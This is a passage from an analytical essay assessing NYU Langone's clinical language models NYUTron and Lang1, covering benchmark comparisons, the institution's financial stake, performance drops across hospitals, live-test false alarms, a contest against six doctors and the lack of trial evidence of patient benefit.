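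GPT-4o was also nearly two years old when this version of the paper appeared, and DeepSeek R1 was more than a year old. GPT-4o has fallen well behind newer models at diagnosis. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 simulated consultations written by clinicians, and GPT-4o reached the right diagnosis in 66.4% of them, compared with 90.7% for Claude Opus 5. Newer models might still do badly on ReMedE, since better diagnosis need not mean better predictions of insurance denials, but GPT-4o's result doesn't show whether they would.

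*KlinikeBench* also supports the group's broader point with results from current models. Each model had to question a simulated patient, order the right tests and record a diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 had the best result, but it met every requirement in only 29.4% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in 24.3%. The strict scoring may make the failure rate look worse than it is. The median case has five required actions, and a model that completed each of them 85% of the time would complete all five in just 44% of cases, which is about how often Claude Opus 5 completed all the required actions. Some of the failures will be a single missed step in an otherwise sound consultation. Even so, no one could have told from a diagnosis score of 90.7% that required steps were missing in more than half of the cases.

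### NYU's stake in hospital-built models

Jiang and colleagues conclude that hospitals do best by training their own small models, and NYU Langone has a financial interest in that conclusion. It runs a consortium that distributes NYUTron to non-profit hospitals and academic medical centres for $100,000 a year over three years. On its invitation page, NYU Langone states that GPT-4 could not match NYUTron in internal studies, and estimates that running GPT-4 around the clock would cost about $500,000 a year, compared with less than $1,000 for NYUTron. GPT-4 is now several generations old. Training Lang1-1B cost about $180,000 in computing at cloud prices, less than the $300,000 for three years of membership, though a hospital would also need the staff and the records.

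Outsiders cannot yet rerun ReMedE because the patient records are private. The group plans to let trusted researchers submit models for scoring, which would best address doubts about which models it chose to compare with Lang1. On records from a Boston hospital, Lang1 beat general and biomedical models of similar size, but that result doesn't show how it would compare with the largest models there.

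Independent evidence on specialised models is mixed. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, compared 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and found that models with extra medical training generally beat the general models they came from. The top places still went to general-purpose models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Most of these benchmarks are exams or written exercises, so they say little about predicting readmissions. (Some of the authors work for a company, Sophont.)

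Oermann's own complaint about unverified training data could also be made about Lang1. Its source text consisted of 80 billion tokens of clinical notes and 627 billion tokens from a public collection of web pages, books, code and other material, so about 89% came from the internet. The collection's developers had removed duplicates, but that doesn't check facts. The team drew equally from the two sources, so internet text made up only half of what Lang1 trained on. Over 314.5 billion tokens of training, the model went through the notes roughly twice and saw about a quarter of the web text.

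The risk is smaller than for a chatbot, since Lang1 chooses among fixed answers about a patient and would not tell anyone that vaccines do not work. False text could still distort a prediction in ways that an average AUC would not reveal, for the same reason that MedQA did not detect the poisoned models. The group could check for this by comparing Lang1, patient by patient, with the one-billion-parameter version it trained on clinical notes alone.

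## Clinical validation and the role of the doctor

ReMedE is closer to hospital work than an exam is, but it still scores models on old notes, which is the weakest evidence a hospital can have. Accuracy on past records shows only that a model would have ranked earlier patients well. A test at another hospital shows whether the model learned more than patterns specific to the hospital where it was trained. A prospective test shows whether it works in live use, on new patients as they arrive. Even a model that passes all these tests may not leave patients better off. Showing that it does requires comparing patients whose doctors had the model with patients whose doctors did not, preferably with random assignment.

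NYUTron's readmission model did well on past records and nearly as well on new patients, but lost accuracy when the team moved it between hospitals. There is still no published evidence that it benefits patients.

### Performance at other hospitals

Oermann warned about this problem in 2018, when he worked at Mount Sinai and was senior author of *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them on images from three hospital systems. A model trained at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 75.0% there and 69.5% at Mount Sinai. A model trained at Mount Sinai scored 80.2% there and 71.7% at the NIH. A third model, trained on images from both places, scored 93.1% on new images from those places but 81.5% on images from Indiana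 University.

The 93.1% was misleading even as a measure of performance on X-rays from the two hospitals that supplied the training data. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would have scored 86.1%. The researchers also found that a model could identify which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. A model could therefore get much of its score by recognising the hospital instead of the disease.

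Zech and colleagues found a statistically significant drop in performance in three of five comparisons. That count probably understates the problem, because the other two comparisons used the Indiana images, only 39 of which showed pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop. Mount Sinai's model scored 75.6% on the Indiana images, 4.6 points lower than on Mount Sinai's own.

Ridley's *How well does imaging AI perform in the real world?* quotes Oermann's advice to hospitals: "Don't trust any algorithms without validating them on your local data, patients, or protocols!" He told Imaging Technology News (2018) that the findings "should give pause to those considering rapid deployment" without rigorous testing in the settings where doctors would use the tools.

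Five years later, his group ran a similar test on NYUTron. The team trained one version at Tisch Hospital in Manhattan and tested it in Brooklyn, then did the reverse. Oermann told Healthcare Innovation that performance dropped in both cases, "unsurprisingly", because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. He said that fine-tuning on notes from the new hospital could "salvage it to a certain extent". In an account for physicians from NYU Langone Health, he left out the qualification and said, "We salvaged the performance drop by fine-tuning the model locally." Jiang and colleagues found that local fine-tuning always worked better than fine-tuning at the other site, but this doesn't show that the recovery was complete.

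The test was also mild, because the two hospitals belong to the same system and use the same electronic records. Rahman, Jiang, Oermann and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at all four hospitals in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*. They started from NYUTron's pretrained parameters and predicted readmission from admission notes. The model did worse at hospitals with fewer notes, and for patients who were elderly, had several chronic illnesses or had government insurance. Fine-tuning separately for each hospital raised the AUC by between 0.25% and 11.74%, and helped most where data was scarce. A good average across a hospital system can therefore hide poor performance at one site or in one group of patients.

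Oermann told Costa that other hospitals could adopt NYUTron and fine-tune it with "a small sample of local data", which he called "within reach of almost everyone in healthcare". The computing may be within reach, but hospitals might need more than a small sample, since NYUTron needed about 10,000 labelled notes to do reasonably well at NYU itself.

### The test on new patients

From January to April 2022, NYUTron read discharge notes as doctors signed them, and the team later checked which patients had come back within 30 days. This was the live test in which it had an AUC of 78.7% and caught 82.3% of readmissions (its recall). Its precision was much lower, at 20.58%, so most of its flags were false alarms:

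| | Came back within 30 days | Did not come back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,692 | about 10,390 | about 13,080 |
| Not flagged | 579 | about 15,625 | about 16,205 |
| Total | 3,271 | 26,015 | 29,286 |

NYUTron flagged nearly 45% of all discharges. About 21% of the flagged patients returned, compared with 3.6% of the others. That difference might justify an inexpensive response such as a phone call, but not keeping every flagged patient for another night, which would have taken 13,000 extra nights in four months.

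NYUTron's recall also includes readmissions that nobody wanted to prevent, because the team counted planned returns as well as unplanned ones. Physicians reviewed 100 of the readmissions that NYUTron had correctly predicted and found that 39 were planned. The model had given those patients an average risk of 82.1%, against 31.9% for the unplanned cases. The notes for the planned cases may well have mentioned the next admission, for example a scheduled round of chemotherapy.

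The reviewers judged 27 of the 100 readmissions preventable. If that share held for all 2,692, about 730 would be preventable, or one for every 18 flags. The true share could be well above or below 27%, because the 100 cases may not be a random sample. The paper's main text calls them random, but its methods section describes taking the ten highest-risk and ten lowest-risk cases from each of five departments.

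### Do patients benefit?

Oermann confirmed to Healthcare Innovation in 2023 that a clinical trial was next. Costa reported that the trial would test whether interventions based on NYUTron's predictions reduced readmissions. Jiang and colleagues wrote that the "ultimate validation" had to come from randomised trials. More than three years later, the group does not appear to have published a result, and it is unclear whether the trial began.

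NYU Langone has planned a study of a related tool. According to Tundra Space's *AI SNF Discharge Quality Improvement Project*, a copy of a trial registry entry, clinicians will see a patient's risk of going to a skilled nursing facility, rated high, intermediate or low, along with an AI summary of the admission note. In the control condition, the software hides the rating. This looks like the nursing-facility tool that uses NYUTron, though the entry does not name the model. The study was due to run from September 2026 to March 2027. Hiding the rating is a good design, but the entry lists only 30 participants. Unless those are clinicians with many patients each, the study is unlikely to show whether patients do better.

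Other trials at NYU Langone show that a benefit should not be assumed. NYU Langone Health's *Rapid Randomized Controlled Trial Lab* reports that 19,000 phone calls to patients after discharge "did nothing to reduce risk of readmission". Jiang and colleagues suggest follow-up calls as one response to NYUTron's predictions. Oermann had told Costa that insights into efficiency mean "more beds". In another of the lab's trials, showing clinicians a risk score for covid-19 patients was safe but did not shorten stays, so it freed no beds.

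These trials did not involve NYUTron, and another of the lab's results is more encouraging. Telephone reminders about screening appointments worked better when staff targeted the patients least likely to attend. Knowing who is at risk can help if the hospital can respond effectively. For readmissions, finding an effective response may be harder than making the prediction.

A trial of NYUTron would not need to take long. If its alerts prevented one readmission in ten, the rate would fall from 11.2% to 10.1%. A trial would need about 24,000 discharges, half with alerts and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. NYU Langone had more than that during the four-month live test. The trial would have to be larger if the hospital randomised doctors instead of patients, or if the benefit were smaller.

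### NYUTron against six doctors

Press coverage in 2023 gave much attention to a contest between NYUTron and six doctors. The contest used past cases, although NYU Langone Health describes it as happening in real time. The doctors read 20 discharge summaries and predicted whether each patient would be readmitted within 30 days. NYUTron identified nine of the eleven patients who had been readmitted and raised one false alarm among the other nine. The median doctor had the same false alarm rate but identified only half of the readmissions.

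The gap between NYUTron and the doctors is three or four patients. The sample had only 11 readmissions, so the true share of readmissions that NYUTron catches could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 98%. Five of the six doctors were neurosurgeons or neurosurgery residents, and the sixth was an intensive-care resident, so they were probably judging many patients unlike their own. They also had only the text, whereas a doctor discharging a patient has met the person.

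The sample probably also made the model look more accurate than it is. In the live test, with the same cut-off, NYUTron wrongly flagged 40% of the patients who did not come back, compared with one in nine in the sample. At a 40% rate, a sample of nine such patients would produce at most one false alarm only about 7% of the time.

Oermann said in interviews that one doctor beat the model. He told AFP, in a story Dawn printed, that "the most senior physician" had "superhuman performance", and he told Healthcare Innovation that the doctor had an "uncanny ability" to predict which patients would return. The text of the *Nature* paper gives only medians for the doctors and does not mention this one. The doctor may be very skilled, but when six people judge 20 cases, one can easily come out ahead by luck.

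Oermann told AFP the lesson was that technology need not always be superhuman, and that "it's going to really bring up that baseline". This is a sensible goal, but the doctors in the contest worked without the model, so it did not test whether they would have done better with it. For the baseline to rise, weaker doctors would have to accept the model's correct advice and the exceptional one would have to know when to ignore it.

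### What oversight would take

Oermann has consistently described these programs as help for doctors. AFP paraphrased him as saying that AI will never be a substitute for the physician-patient relationship. Medical Xpress' *New 'AI doctor' predicts hospital readmission and other health outcomes* (2023), a copy of NYU Langone's press release, paraphrases him as cautioning that NYUTron is a support tool and not a replacement for a provider's judgment about an individual patient. He told NYU Langone that, once safeguards improve, he hopes to see "trusted clinical adjuncts" that are "capable of aiding physicians" in diagnosis or treatment.

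He may have said more since. Fordham University's *Ignation AI* announces an October 2026 conference on AI "through a Jesuit lens", and the university has a speaker's biography of him for it, but no record of his remarks there seems to be public.

A hospital could let software make some decisions and still keep the relationship between doctor and patient intact. Jiang and colleagues write that physicians should supervise every intervention, but also that many operational uses "can probably be fully automated". They class predicting length of stay as an operational task. But if a hospital plans its beds around a forecast that a patient will leave on Thursday, the doctor deciding whether the patient is ready may feel pressure to agree.

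A readmission prediction is hard to supervise because nobody can check it on the day it is made. A doctor can only judge whether it fits what he or she knows about the patient, including anything in the part of a long note that NYUTron did not read. The live test produced about 109 flags a day across the hospitals. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take nine hours of doctors' time a day, most of it spent on patients who would not be readmitted. Doctors may reasonably start to ignore the flags.

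Jiang and colleagues warn that doctors and administrators could over-rely on NYUTron because it fits so smoothly into their work. The danger is greatest for patients like the 579 it failed to flag, since a doctor who sees a low score might skip a follow-up visit they would otherwise have arranged. The published tests do not measure how often this happens. A hospital could measure it by showing doctors past cases, some with wrong predictions, and counting how many of the wrong predictions they reject.

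Individual doctors would also struggle to notice a gradual decline in a model's accuracy, because each sees too few patients. NYUTron's accuracy varied from month to month and between departments, so someone at the hospital has to keep comparing its predictions with what happened to patients. Jiang and colleagues call for continuous supervision of this kind.

### Faster deployment or stricter proof

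In the Owkin profile, Oermann complained about the "last mile", saying that validated AI tools "don't actually get deployed to impact patient care". In the 2023 press release, he said that NYUTron's models can be "easily built and quickly implemented". These statements contrast sharply with his 2018 warning about rapid deployment, but they are not simply a reversal. In 2018 he asked for testing on local patients, and the live test at NYU Langone provided it.

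The complaint is weaker where it depends on validation on data being enough, because some of the tools that never reach patients should not be used. The X-ray model had passed a test on past records with an AUC of 93.1%, but its AUC fell by nearly 12 points in Indiana.

If a tool works, patients also go without its benefit while researchers collect proof. The amount of proof required should depend on what happens when the tool is wrong. A mistaken readmission email mostly wastes a doctor's time or gives false reassurance, while a mistaken drug recommendation could kill someone. For a tool like NYUTron, a hospital could switch on the alerts for a random half of its patients and compare the two groups, gathering evidence while the tool is in use. NYU Langone's trial lab has completed 47 trials, so it has the experience to do this.

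NYU Langone offers NYUTron to other hospitals. Under Oermann's 2018 rule, each hospital should test it on its own patients before trusting it. No published results yet show whether it reduced readmissions at NYU.
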